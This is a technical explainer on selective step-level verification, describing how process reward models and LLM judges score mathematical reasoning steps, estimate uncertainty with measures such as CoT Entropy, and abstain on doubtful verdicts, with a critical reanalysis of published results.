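# Selective step-level verification: reward models that abstain on uncertain reasoning steps

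## What it means for a step checker to abstain

Language models usually solve mathematical problems by writing out intermediate steps before the final answer. A step checker is a model that reads these steps and judges each one. Because some of its judgements are wrong, selective step-level verification gives each judgement an uncertainty score and makes the checker abstain when that score is too high. A reader, or a program choosing between several solutions, then relies only on the judgements most likely to be correct.

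Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate step checking with a short algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? An invented solution with a mistake in it might run like this:

1. Let the numerator be x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
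4. Expanding gives 5x = 6x − 14.
5. Subtracting 6x from both sides gives x = −14.
6. A numerator should be positive, so x = 14.

Step 5 is wrong. Subtracting 6x from 5x leaves −x, so the line should read −x = −14. Step 6 then drops a minus sign for a reason unrelated to the algebra, and the two errors cancel, giving the correct numerator, 14.

A program that checks only the last line against an answer key gives this solution full marks. A working step checker flags step 5. Researchers call a solution like this, with a right answer but flawed reasoning, a false positive.

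Real models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, quote a solution that doubles a daily count of 6 face masks because "there are 2 days in a day" and so arrives at the correct total of 12. On harder problems, such solutions can be common. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, asked mathematics graduate students to read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. Both models had been trained with rewards for correct final answers, and they got 117 answers right, or 80.1%. The readers accepted the reasoning behind only about half of those 117, and behind none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

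### What a checker outputs

A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained a language model to predict one token after each step, and they use the probability of the "correct" token as the step's score. To compare whole solutions, they multiply the step scores, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Six steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.74, which falls to 0.08 if one of the six drops to 0.10. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the lowest step score instead of the product.

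A judge model produces a similar number without special training. It is an ordinary language model prompted to say whether a step contains an error, and in this role it acts as a generative PRM. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) give the judge the problem, the preceding steps and the step to be checked, and ask for brief reasoning followed by "yes" or "no". They take the model's probabilities for those two words and rescale them to add up to 1. If "no" has probability 0.60 and "yes" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the verdict is "no error" and the step's score is 0.75.

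### Two meanings of a step score

Two checkers can both score the same step between 0 and 1 but measure different things. The score may estimate local correctness, which is whether the step is valid given what came before. Or it may estimate the prefix success probability, which is how often a particular model would reach the right final answer if it continued from that step.

Human labellers judge local correctness. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered cases such as a technically valid but misleading step. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For nearly all of it, labelling stopped at the first negative step, because correctness becomes hard to define after that. Step 6 above, for example, states the true value of x but doesn't follow from step 5. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) deals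 with this by labelling prefixes (the problem plus all steps so far), so once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix also counts as wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise defines the task as locating the first error.

Human labels are expensive, and Wang and colleagues wanted a substitute that needed only an answer key. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A "completer" model continues the solution from that step N times (they used N = 8), and a program counts the K continuations that reach the correct answer. The soft label is K/N. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. These are Monte Carlo labels, and K/N estimates the prefix success probability, with sampling noise because it uses only eight continuations.

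The two meanings give different labels to the wrong step in the algebra example. Suppose a completer continues from step 5 eight times. In five runs it substitutes −14 back into the fraction, gets 2/7 where it should get 2/5, and corrects the sign. The other three runs end in −14. The soft label is then 0.625 and the hard label is 1, but a human marks the step as an error. Conversely, a sound first step on a very hard problem gets a label of 0 if the completer is too weak to finish.

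*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels from seven different completers with the human labels for steps in the PRM800K test data. Agreement ranged from 61% to 66.5%, and larger completers did not reliably agree more. When a second model removed successful continuations that had explicitly corrected the step in question, agreement rose to 71% at best. Self-repair therefore explains some of the mismatch, but clearly not all of it.

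What a checker measures also depends on the labels it was trained on. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use "PRM" only for models that predict whether the current step is correct, and call models that predict future success "value models". They trained checkers on three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Checkers trained on human labels had an average F1 score (defined below) of 56.5, compared with 46.5 for labels from a judge model and 40.1 for Monte Carlo labels, even though the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of either of the other two.

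The order flipped when the same checkers had to pick the best of eight sampled solutions (Best-of-N). The Monte Carlo checker came first with 65.9% correct answers, and the human-labelled one came last with 64.9%. These scores are only one point apart, and all three checkers did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers (66.2%), so the flip is much weaker evidence of a difference between the checkers than the sixteen-point gap in finding errors.

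Whether a score of 0.5 indicates uncertainty, and so a reason to abstain, depends on what the score measures. For local correctness, it means the checker is uncertain whether the step is valid, but for prefix success it may be a precise estimate that half of all continuations succeed. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a process reward model (PRM) to output a reliability estimate separate from the success probability.

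### Coverage and selective error

To abstain is to issue no verdict on a step, or to ignore the verdict, because its uncertainty is too high. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write such a system as a pair (f, g). The classifier f makes a prediction for an input x, and the selection function g(x) equals 1 if the system releases the prediction and 0 if it answers "don't know". Usually g just compares a confidence score with a threshold. Two quantities then describe how the system performs:

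- Coverage is the share of cases on which it does not abstain, E[g(x)].
- Selective error is the error rate among the cases it keeps: the probability that a case is both kept and wrong, divided by coverage.

Here is a toy example with ten verdicts on ten steps, sorted by confidence.

| Step | Confidence | Checker's verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | correct | correct |
| B | 0.97 | error | error |
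| C | 0.95 | correct | correct |
| D | 0.93 | correct | correct |
| E | 0.90 | error | error |
| F | 0.84 | correct | error |
| G | 0.77 | correct | correct |
| H | 0.70 | error | correct |
| I | 0.62 | correct | correct |
| J | 0.55 | correct | error |

The checker is wrong about F, H and J. Raising the threshold removes those verdicts, along with some good ones:

| Verdicts kept | Coverage | Selective error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
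|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Confidence at least 0.75 | 70% | 14% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Confidence at least 0.90 | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last three columns treat "contains an error" as the thing to detect. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high. (In this vocabulary a "false positive" is a sound step that the checker flags, which is confusingly different from the right-answer-wrong-reasoning sense above.)

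F1 is preferable to accuracy here because wrong steps are rare. In the sample of PRM800K that Ye and colleagues used, 129 of 1,152 steps contained errors. A checker that labeled every step correct would have 88.8% accuracy and an F1 of zero.

But a rising F1 on the kept verdicts means that those verdicts are more trustworthy, and it can rise without the checker catching any more errors. The ten toy steps contain four real errors, and the checker catches two of them, B and E, at every threshold. Recall rises from 0.50 to 1.00 only because the missed errors, F and J, are no longer counted. The same caution applies to the Rejection-F1 that Ye and colleagues report, which is F1 on the most confident X% of verdicts.

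If abstaining carries a penalty of c and a wrong verdict a penalty of 1, the optimal policy is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes for two classes. With c = 0.2, the checker should call a step correct when the probability of correctness is above 0.8, call it an error when the probability is below 0.2, and abstain in between. Applying the rule requires knowing which side of each cut-off the probability falls on, but not its exact value. A checker will apply it badly if the steps it rates at 0.8 are correct only 60% of the time. Such a checker is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies.

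Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that in many applications nobody can sensibly quantify the costs. One can instead fix a tolerable error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) presents both formulations. The confidence score then only has to rank the verdicts correctly, and its absolute values don't matter as long as there is labelled data for setting the threshold.

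### Two policies under one name

"Selective verification" can refer to two policies that use the same uncertainty score in opposite ways. Ye and colleagues use the phrase for relying on verdicts with low uncertainty and discarding the rest. Elsewhere it means selecting the uncertain steps and spending more effort on them.

Discarding takes little effort, but it leaves some steps without a verdict. At the 0.90 threshold in the toy example, there are five such steps, and two of them are wrong. A system can try to resolve these cases with extra effort. Li and colleagues stop sampling solutions once the leading candidate is reliably ahead, and otherwise generate new continuations from uncertain points in the runners-up. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) also reserve extra effort for uncertain cases, but they judge whole answers. Their system reported answers to 77% of a set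 of graduate-level science questions, and 84.2% of those answers were correct. They intend the other 23% for a stronger model, more computation or a human reviewer. Handing a case to a stronger checker is called deferral.

### Origins

The option to abstain is much older than language models. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites papers by Chow from 1957, on character recognition, and from 1970, on the trade-off between errors and rejections. In machine learning, it is called the reject option. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases rejected because they are ambiguous for the model from cases rejected because they look unlike anything in the training data. It also notes that when a system uses the predictor's own output to decide whether to abstain, the result depends heavily on how good the confidence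 measure is. This applies to a judge model that abstains based on its own yes/no probabilities.

Step-level feedback for mathematical reasoning developed in 2022 and 2023 through work by Uesato and colleagues on grade-school word problems and by Lightman and colleagues on competition problems. Uesato and colleagues already let their system abstain when the reward model's score for the chosen solution fell below a threshold. Abstaining on 30% of the questions cut the rate of wrong final answers from 14.1% to 2.7%, and abstaining on half cut it to 1.5%. But the system could only keep or drop an entire solution, even when just one step was uncertain.

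Ye and colleagues appear to have been the first to apply abstention to individual reasoning steps, in February 2025. They had a judge model write several critiques of the same step and computed the uncertainty of its verdict across them, which they called CoT Entropy.

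## How a judge model's uncertainty about a step is measured

The simplest uncertainty score for a judge model uses the rescaled probabilities of "yes" and "no" described in the previous section. A rescaled probability near 0 or 1 means the verdict is confident, and one near 0.5 means it is uncertain. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) apply this score to whole answers, after adding together the probabilities of all tokens that express the same verdict.

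Entropy expresses this as a single number. If p is the probability of "no error", the entropy of the verdict is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at ln 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), when p is 0.5. The earlier example, with 0.75 on "no error", has an entropy of 0.56 nats. For a two-way verdict, sorting steps by entropy gives the same order as sorting them by how close p is to 0.5.

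### Why one reading can mislead

A judge can give its verdict immediately or write a critique of the step first, and either choice distorts the reading.

A judge that answers immediately has not worked through the step. Ye and colleagues prompted Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, to judge steps with and without written reasoning. Its F1 for finding errors was 0.400 with reasoning and 0.352 without. Its accuracy was higher without reasoning (83.8% against 77.4%) because it then called nearly every step correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise found that judges comparing and scoring answers became less consistent when the prompt forbade explanation.

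If the judge writes a critique first, its verdict mostly repeats the critique's conclusion. Suppose the critique ends by pointing out a lost minus sign. The probability of "yes" (there is an error) is then close to 1. Another critique of the same step might overlook the sign and give "no" a probability close to 1. The verdict's probability after a single critique therefore doesn't show that the judge could have reached the opposite verdict.

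Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing in judges that rate responses from 1 to 9. With the scale converted to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating was 0.103 when it rated directly and 0.039 when it explained itself first. When they used the mean of the distribution as the rating, judges were more accurate without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons. These judges were predicting human preferences between responses, though, and writing out the reasoning may help more when checking algebra.

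The yes/no probability also leaves out some of what the judge has computed. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's internal activations at the point of the verdict. They measured what share of the wrong answers a reviewer would find by reading only the 5% of answers that each score ranked least trustworthy. Across three models and two mathematics datasets, a reviewer using the probe would find 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than one using the yes/no probability. But the probe needs labelled answers to train on, and it ranked answers less accurately when its training data came from the other dataset.

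### CoT Entropy

Ye and colleagues keep the written critique but sample it several times. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for reasoning that a model writes out before answering.) For each step of a solution, their procedure is as follows:

1. Sample ten critiques of the step at temperature 1.0, a setting that lets the wording and the reasoning vary. Each critique ends in "yes" or "no".
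2. After each critique, read the rescaled probabilities of "yes" and "no".
3. Average these probabilities over the ten critiques.
4. Compute the entropy of the average.

The prompt tells the judge to look only at the transition from the earlier steps to the new one, and not to object if the step leaves something for later.

Write x for everything the judge has been given, c for a critique and e for a verdict. The formula is then

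P(e | x) = Σ_c p(e | x, c) · p(c | x)

CoT Entropy = −Σ_e P(e | x) ln P(e | x)

The first line sums over every critique the judge could write, which is impossible to compute, but a plain average over sampled critiques estimates the sum. The judge produces each critique c with probability p(c | x), so the average already weights critiques by their probability. Multiplying by p(c | x) again would apply that weight twice.

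Take step 5 of the algebra solution in the previous section, which wrongly goes from 5x = 6x − 14 to x = −14. Suppose seven critiques accept the step and three notice the missing minus sign. If we only count verdicts, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

That is close to the maximum of 0.69, so a checker with a reasonable threshold would abstain. Abstaining helps here because the majority is wrong.

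Counting verdicts in this way is the discrete variant of CoT Entropy. It needs only the judge's text, so it works with models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities. But ten votes can split in only six ways, from 10–0 to 5–5, so the entropy can take only six values: 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.61, 0.67 and 0.69. Every step on which the critiques agree scores zero, and the checker can't rank those steps against each other. The critiques can also all agree by chance. If one critique in ten would flag a step, there is a 35% chance that ten samples contain no flag.

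The full version uses the token probabilities, which can change the result considerably. Suppose the vote is still seven to three, but the seven accepting critiques each lead to a probability of 0.95 for "no error", while the three objections are weak and each leave it at 0.40. The average is 0.785 and the entropy falls to 0.52. Now suppose the acceptances are weak, at 0.60, and the objections are strong, at 0.05. The average drops to 0.435, the entropy rises to 0.68, and "error" becomes the more likely verdict even though most critiques voted for "no error".

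Ye and colleagues' verbal description of the method, read literally, doesn't match the formula, so anyone reimplementing it has to choose between them. They describe summing the probabilities of the critiques that reached the same verdict. Under this reading, a critique that ends in "no" with probability 0.60 adds 0.60 to "no error" and nothing to "error". In the last example, the totals would be 4.2 and 2.85, which rescale to 0.60 for "no error". The formula gives 0.435 because it also counts the 0.40 that each critique that weakly accepts the step assigns to "error".

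The verdict comes from an eleventh generation, which Ye and colleagues sample at temperature 0.1 to keep it close to the judge's most likely output. The entropy therefore measures how much the ten critiques disagree with each other, not whether they agree with the verdict. If the eleventh generation flags an error and nine of the ten critiques find none, the entropy by the discrete count is only 0.33, so the flag would pass as fairly confident even though nine critiques contradict it. Scoring each verdict by its own average probability, 0.1 in this case, would avoid the problem.

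### The debt to semantic entropy

CoT Entropy adapts a method for detecting made-up answers to factual questions. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". Entropy computed over the exact words treats these as three different answers and makes the model look uncertain. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They put two answers in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other.

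Grouping a step checker's critiques is trivial because there are only two possible verdicts. A critique that reports a sign error and one that reports a division by zero both count as "error". This removes a source of mistakes. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the grouping separated answers with a full date from answers with only the year, and so indicated uncertainty where there was little. But three critiques that report three different errors count as full agreement, although the differences may be a sign that the judge is guessing.

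The two methods also weight their samples differently. Standard semantic entropy weights each sample by the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for length. CoT Entropy gives every sampled critique equal weight and uses only the probabilities of the verdict that follows it. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) argue for equal weights in semantic entropy too, and report that this outperformed the original implementation. They also warn that estimates from so few samples vary a lot between runs.

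### Other scores from the same samples

Ye and colleagues compared CoT Entropy with three older kinds of score, and CoT Entropy performed best in their tests. The older scores also use sampled critiques, so the four differ in what they extract from the text.

Naive entropy averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in the critiques, adjusted for length. In a forty-token critique, the verdict is a single token, and the other thirty-nine mostly reflect choices of wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. A judge that can explain a correct step in many ways therefore gets a high entropy score even if it is certain of the verdict.

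In P(True), the judge model is shown its own main verdict next to the ten alternatives, and the score is the probability it gives to the main verdict being true. Farquhar and colleagues improved this method by putting up to twenty solved examples in the prompt. Ye and colleagues used none, so their comparison tests a weaker version. P(True) also relies on a single reading of one token's probability, so it has the difficulties described above.

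The third kind compares the critiques as texts. An embedding model turns each critique into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The uncertainty score is high when the average similarity over all pairs of critiques is low. This method needs no token probabilities from the judge, but it needs a second model, and the result depends on which one is used. It also measures similarity of topic as much as agreement, so "the subtraction is correct" and "the subtraction is incorrect" count as similar even though they are opposite verdicts.

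### Letting the judge answer "unknown"

A more direct approach gives the judge a third verdict. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had models label each option of multiple-choice medical questions TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN. The models tended to state lower confidence when they answered UNKNOWN, so they were not using it at random, but they rarely used it. On 1,000 questions from one dataset, GPT-5.5 answered UNKNOWN for 2.1% of the options and DeepSeek-R1 for 0.3%. GPT-5.5 was right on 89.7% of the options it decided, compared with 88.9% when it had to decide all of them.

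The same tendency appears in fact-checking. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had four judges choose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". The prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail, with three worked examples. When the dataset labelled a claim's evidence as conflicting, the judges still chose "supports" or "refutes" in 21% to 48% of cases. Xu then asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered yes in about two thirds of the cases where they had chosen "supports" or "refutes".

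Judges rarely answer "unknown", which is a problem for selective verification because the user can't control how often they abstain. If a judge abstains on 2% of steps, the user can't select the most reliable 70% of its verdicts. With a numerical score, the user can set the threshold for abstaining.

### Disagreement between critiques and doubt within them

Ten critiques can produce the same average for different reasons. They may contradict each other, each with great certainty, or they may all leave the verdict open. Ye and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the total entropy into two parts:

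- The part within critiques is the average of the ten separate entropies, each computed from the verdict probabilities after one critique.
- The part between critiques is the total entropy minus that average. It measures how much the critiques disagree.

The table applies this to four versions of the example. In each, seven critiques vote "no error" and three vote "error", so the discrete variant always gives 0.61.

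| Probability of "no error" after each critique | Average | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 1.00, three at 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Seven at 0.95, three at 0.40 | 0.785 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Seven at 0.60, three at 0.05 | 0.435 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| All ten at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

The vote in the last row can split seven to three because the judge samples its verdict. If "no error" has a probability of 0.70, the judge will write "yes" (there is an error) about three times in ten.

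Ye and colleagues use the standard statistical terms, calling the part between critiques epistemic uncertainty and the part within them aleatoric uncertainty. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but generally not aleatoric uncertainty. In step checking, epistemic uncertainty would mean that the judge doesn't know enough mathematics, and aleatoric uncertainty would mean that the correct label is debatable. Ye and colleagues found that the epistemic part was almost as good as the total at picking out wrong verdicts and better than the aleatoric part. They concluded that most of the errors they identified come from gaps in the judge's knowledge.

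That conclusion is doubtful, because the procedure may push most of the uncertainty into the epistemic part. If a critique settles the verdict, the uncertainty left after it is close to zero, whatever caused the critiques to disagree. The first row of the table is then the typical case. Xu measured how strong this effect can be in a fact-checking judge that, like Ye and colleagues' judge, wrote its reasoning before its verdict. Over 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict it gave was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. For a yes/no verdict at 0.99998, the entropy within a critique is about 0.0002 nats, so practically all of a total of 0.61 nats would count as epistemic.

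In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked models whether a given object was present in an image, and tested whether the entropy of the answer token could separate right "yes" answers from wrong ones. Singal measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.899 for a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly and 0.492 for the version that reasons first. But GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also reasons first, reached 0.716, so whether entropy remains informative after reasoning seems to depend on how developers train the model.

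The evidence on the judge that Ye and colleagues used is indirect. The full version of CoT Entropy did better than the discrete variant, so the token probabilities must have contained some information. We can't tell from this how large the uncertainty within critiques was, because the tests depend on the order of the scores, and a difference between 0.9999 and 0.999 is enough to put two steps in order.

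Another objection is that the disagreement between critiques, which Ye and colleagues call epistemic, doesn't fit the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. In the usual theory, the term means uncertainty about a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Estimating it means comparing the model with other models that would fit the training data about as well. Aichberger and colleagues show that, for one fixed model, the entropy of its outputs is entirely aleatoric. By their definition, all of CoT Entropy is aleatoric, including the disagreement between critiques. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that no tractable estimator of the standard quantity exists at the scale of language models.

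Researchers agree on the algebra of the split, but not on whether its two parts should be labelled epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) applies the same kind of split to several agents working on mathematics problems, and describes the identity as exact but the labels as "operational". The labels are also contested in simpler settings. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether these entropy measures capture the two kinds of uncertainty and whether the two should add up to a total. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites several studies in which the two parts were strongly correlated in practice.

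Some critiques will confidently accept a step that is valid but misleading, the kind that PRM800K's labellers could mark as neutral, and others will confidently object to it. The uncertainty then appears between critiques and counts as a gap in the judge's knowledge, although it arises because the question itself is debatable. "Between" and "within" are safer names because they describe only what the calculation does.

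The total uncertainty is enough to decide when to abstain, because a doubtful verdict is worth withholding whatever the cause. The cause matters more when choosing what to do next. A stronger checker can fill a gap in knowledge, but it can't settle whether a misleading step counts as an error. Neither part of the uncertainty can be used to detect a mistake that the judge makes in all ten critiques. Detecting it would require a comparison with a different model.

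### What the sampling costs

Each step takes ten sampled critiques and one verdict, eleven generations in total. The solutions that Ye and colleagues checked had 7.7 steps on average, so one solution took about 85 generations. One pass over their 1,152 test steps took 12,672 generations. Choosing the best of eight solutions this way would take nearly 680 generations per problem, compared with 62 for a judge that gives one verdict per step. The critiques are short and can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows much less than the computation.

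Farquhar and colleagues also chose ten generations for semantic entropy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) says that ten generations take too much computation in many practical cases, and offers a Bayesian estimator that reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. If that saving carried over to step checking, six critiques per step would be enough, and a typical solution would take about 54 generations. But those experiments used semantic entropy to detect false statements, and verdicts on mathematical steps may need more or fewer samples. Trained reward models can avoid sampling by producing an uncertainty estimate with each score.

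## What happened when uncertain verdicts were discarded

Ye and colleagues tested CoT Entropy as a filter and presented the results at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They took 150 of the 500 problems in PRM800K's test split, with solutions written by GPT-4, and had Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct judge all 1,152 steps. Steps that human labellers had marked negative counted as errors, and neutral steps counted as correct. They then discarded the most uncertain verdicts and computed F1 on the rest, averaging the results over five random seeds.

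The labellers had found errors in 129 steps. Each solution in this data ends at its first error, so about 129 of the 150 solutions must contain an error, always in the last step shown.

### The judge before filtering

With every verdict kept, the judge had an accuracy of 77.4% and an F1 of 0.400. Together with the number of steps and errors, these two figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what the judge did. An accuracy of 77.4% means about 260 wrong verdicts. F1 can be written as

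F1 = 2 × caught errors / (2 × caught errors + wrong verdicts)

and solving this for an F1 of 0.400 gives about 87 caught errors. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Judge said "error" | Judge said "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Step contains an error | 87 | 42 |
| Step is correct | 218 | 805 |

Ye and colleagues do not publish these counts, which are calculated from averages over five runs. Elsewhere they give the share of correct verdicts as 0.786, which would change the table slightly, to 82 caught errors, 47 missed errors and 200 false alarms.

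The judge flagged far too many steps: 305, when only 129 steps in total contained errors. About 71% of its flags were false alarms. Its "no error" verdicts were much more reliable, and 42 of 847 (5%) were wrong.

By the same calculation, the judge without written reasoning caught about 51 errors, missed about 78 and raised about 108 false alarms. Writing a critique first helped the judge catch about 36 more errors, but it also led to about 110 more false alarms.

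The judge's F1 of 0.400 was about twice what it would have scored by calling every step an error. But its accuracy, the less useful measure here, was below the 88.8% it would have scored by calling every step correct. Two newer judges, GPT-5-mini and GLM-5.2, had the same problem in *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026). They graded steps from PRM800K with accuracies of 79.0% and 84.4%, below the 91.6% they would have scored by calling every step in the sample sound.

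### What the filter achieved

F1 generally rose as Ye and colleagues discarded more verdicts. They tested coverage levels from 96% down to 60%, and CoT Entropy had the highest Rejection-F1 at each. The results varied more between runs at 60%, where only 691 steps remained.

Three numbers summarise each method. AUROC here measures how well the uncertainty score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, with correct verdicts as the positive class. Precision at any cut-off is therefore the accuracy of the verdicts kept, and AUPRC is roughly an average of that accuracy over strict and loose cut-offs. AU-F1C is the area under the curve of F1 against coverage, for coverage from 30% to 100%.

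Dividing the area under the curve by 0.7, the width of the coverage range it spans, gives the average F1 over that range, which is easier to interpret than an area of 0.348. The last column below shows this average, and the other columns are from Ye and colleagues.

| Uncertainty score | AUROC | AUPRC | AU-F1C | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 | 0.885 | 0.348 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of critiques (NV-Embed) | 0.616 | 0.759 | 0.330 | 0.47 |
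| Similarity of critiques (MiniLM) | 0.661 | 0.862 | 0.304 | 0.43 |
| P(True) | 0.329 | 0.671 | 0.302 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.521 | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.40 |
| Naive entropy | 0.408 | 0.742 | 0.265 | 0.38 |

The random row is a check, because discarding verdicts at random shouldn't change F1 on average. Its F1 of 0.40 matches that of the unfiltered judge.

CoT Entropy thus raised F1 from 0.40 to about 0.50, averaged over coverage levels. By the formula above, this reduced the number of wrong verdicts for every error caught from three to about two, so the judge's mistakes still outnumbered the errors it found, even after filtering.

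AUPRC shows a similar gain. The kept verdicts were correct about 88.5% of the time on average, compared with 78.6% when verdicts were discarded at random, so the selective error fell by almost half.

Ye and colleagues give no summary figures for the discrete variant, which had a lower Rejection-F1 than the full version.

### A trivial rule with a better AUROC

CoT Entropy's AUROC of 0.680 looks less impressive given the reconstructed table, in which most of the judge's flags were wrong and nearly all of its "no error" verdicts were right. A simple rule could treat every flag as uncertain and every "no error" verdict as certain, without sampling any critiques. On the reconstructed counts, its AUROC would be about 0.87 and its AUPRC about 0.93, both higher than CoT Entropy's.

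The rule is useless for finding errors because it discards every flag before any other verdict. F1 would therefore be zero until coverage passed 74%, and AU-F1C would be about 0.09, compared with 0.279 for random discarding.

The opposite rule discards "no error" verdicts before any flags. Its AUROC would be only 0.13, but its AU-F1C would be about 0.29, slightly better than random. The rule raises F1 by removing some of the 42 missed errors from the count.

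CoT Entropy's AU-F1C of 0.348 is well above the scores of both rules. This is the best evidence that CoT Entropy measures more than which verdict the judge gave, since the AUROC and AUPRC don't establish that. A fairer version of those two metrics would rank the flags and the "no error" verdicts separately, and measure whether the uncertain verdicts in each group were more often wrong.

P(True) shows the same split between metrics. Its AUROC of 0.329 is far below chance, so the verdicts it rated as most certain were wrong unusually often. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.671, about the same as CoT Entropy's. Yet even without the reversal, its AU-F1C was above random. A score that tends to rate flags as more certain would produce this combination, and in that case reversing it might raise the AUROC but lower the F1.

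The published figures don't show why P(True) came out backwards. The score measures confidence, not uncertainty, so a missing minus sign may be the cause, but reversals also occur without coding errors. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), three Qwen3.5 models checking factual claims gave higher token probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their right ones, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49. Anyone filtering verdicts should therefore first check the score's direction on some labelled examples.

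### How many caught errors the filter discards

Filtering only removes verdicts, so it can't add to the 87 errors that the judge caught. Ye and colleagues don't report how many of those 87 remain after filtering, or how many of the 129 erroneous steps remain in total.

At 60% coverage, 691 verdicts remain. If the confidence scores of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.68 implies a selective error of roughly 15%, or about 104 wrong verdicts. If F1 at this coverage is 0.50, there is one caught error for every two wrong verdicts, so about 52 caught errors remain.

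| | All verdicts | 60% coverage (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 87 | 52 |
| Wrong verdicts | 260 | 104 |
| Correct "no error" verdicts | 805 | 535 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

On this estimate, the filter removes 60% of the wrong verdicts and 40% of the caught errors. It would discard caught errors about as often as it discards steps in general, and the whole gain in F1 would come from removing the judge's mistakes. The estimate depends on both assumptions. For example, about 43 caught errors would remain with an F1 of 0.45, and about 64 with an F1 of 0.55.

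F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake is left. The 104 wrong verdicts could be all 42 missed errors plus 62 false alarms, or they could all be false alarms, and F1 would be 0.50 either way. About 7% of the remaining "no error" verdicts would be wrong in the first case, up from 5% before filtering, and none would be wrong in the second. That difference would matter a great deal to someone who wants to build on accepted steps.

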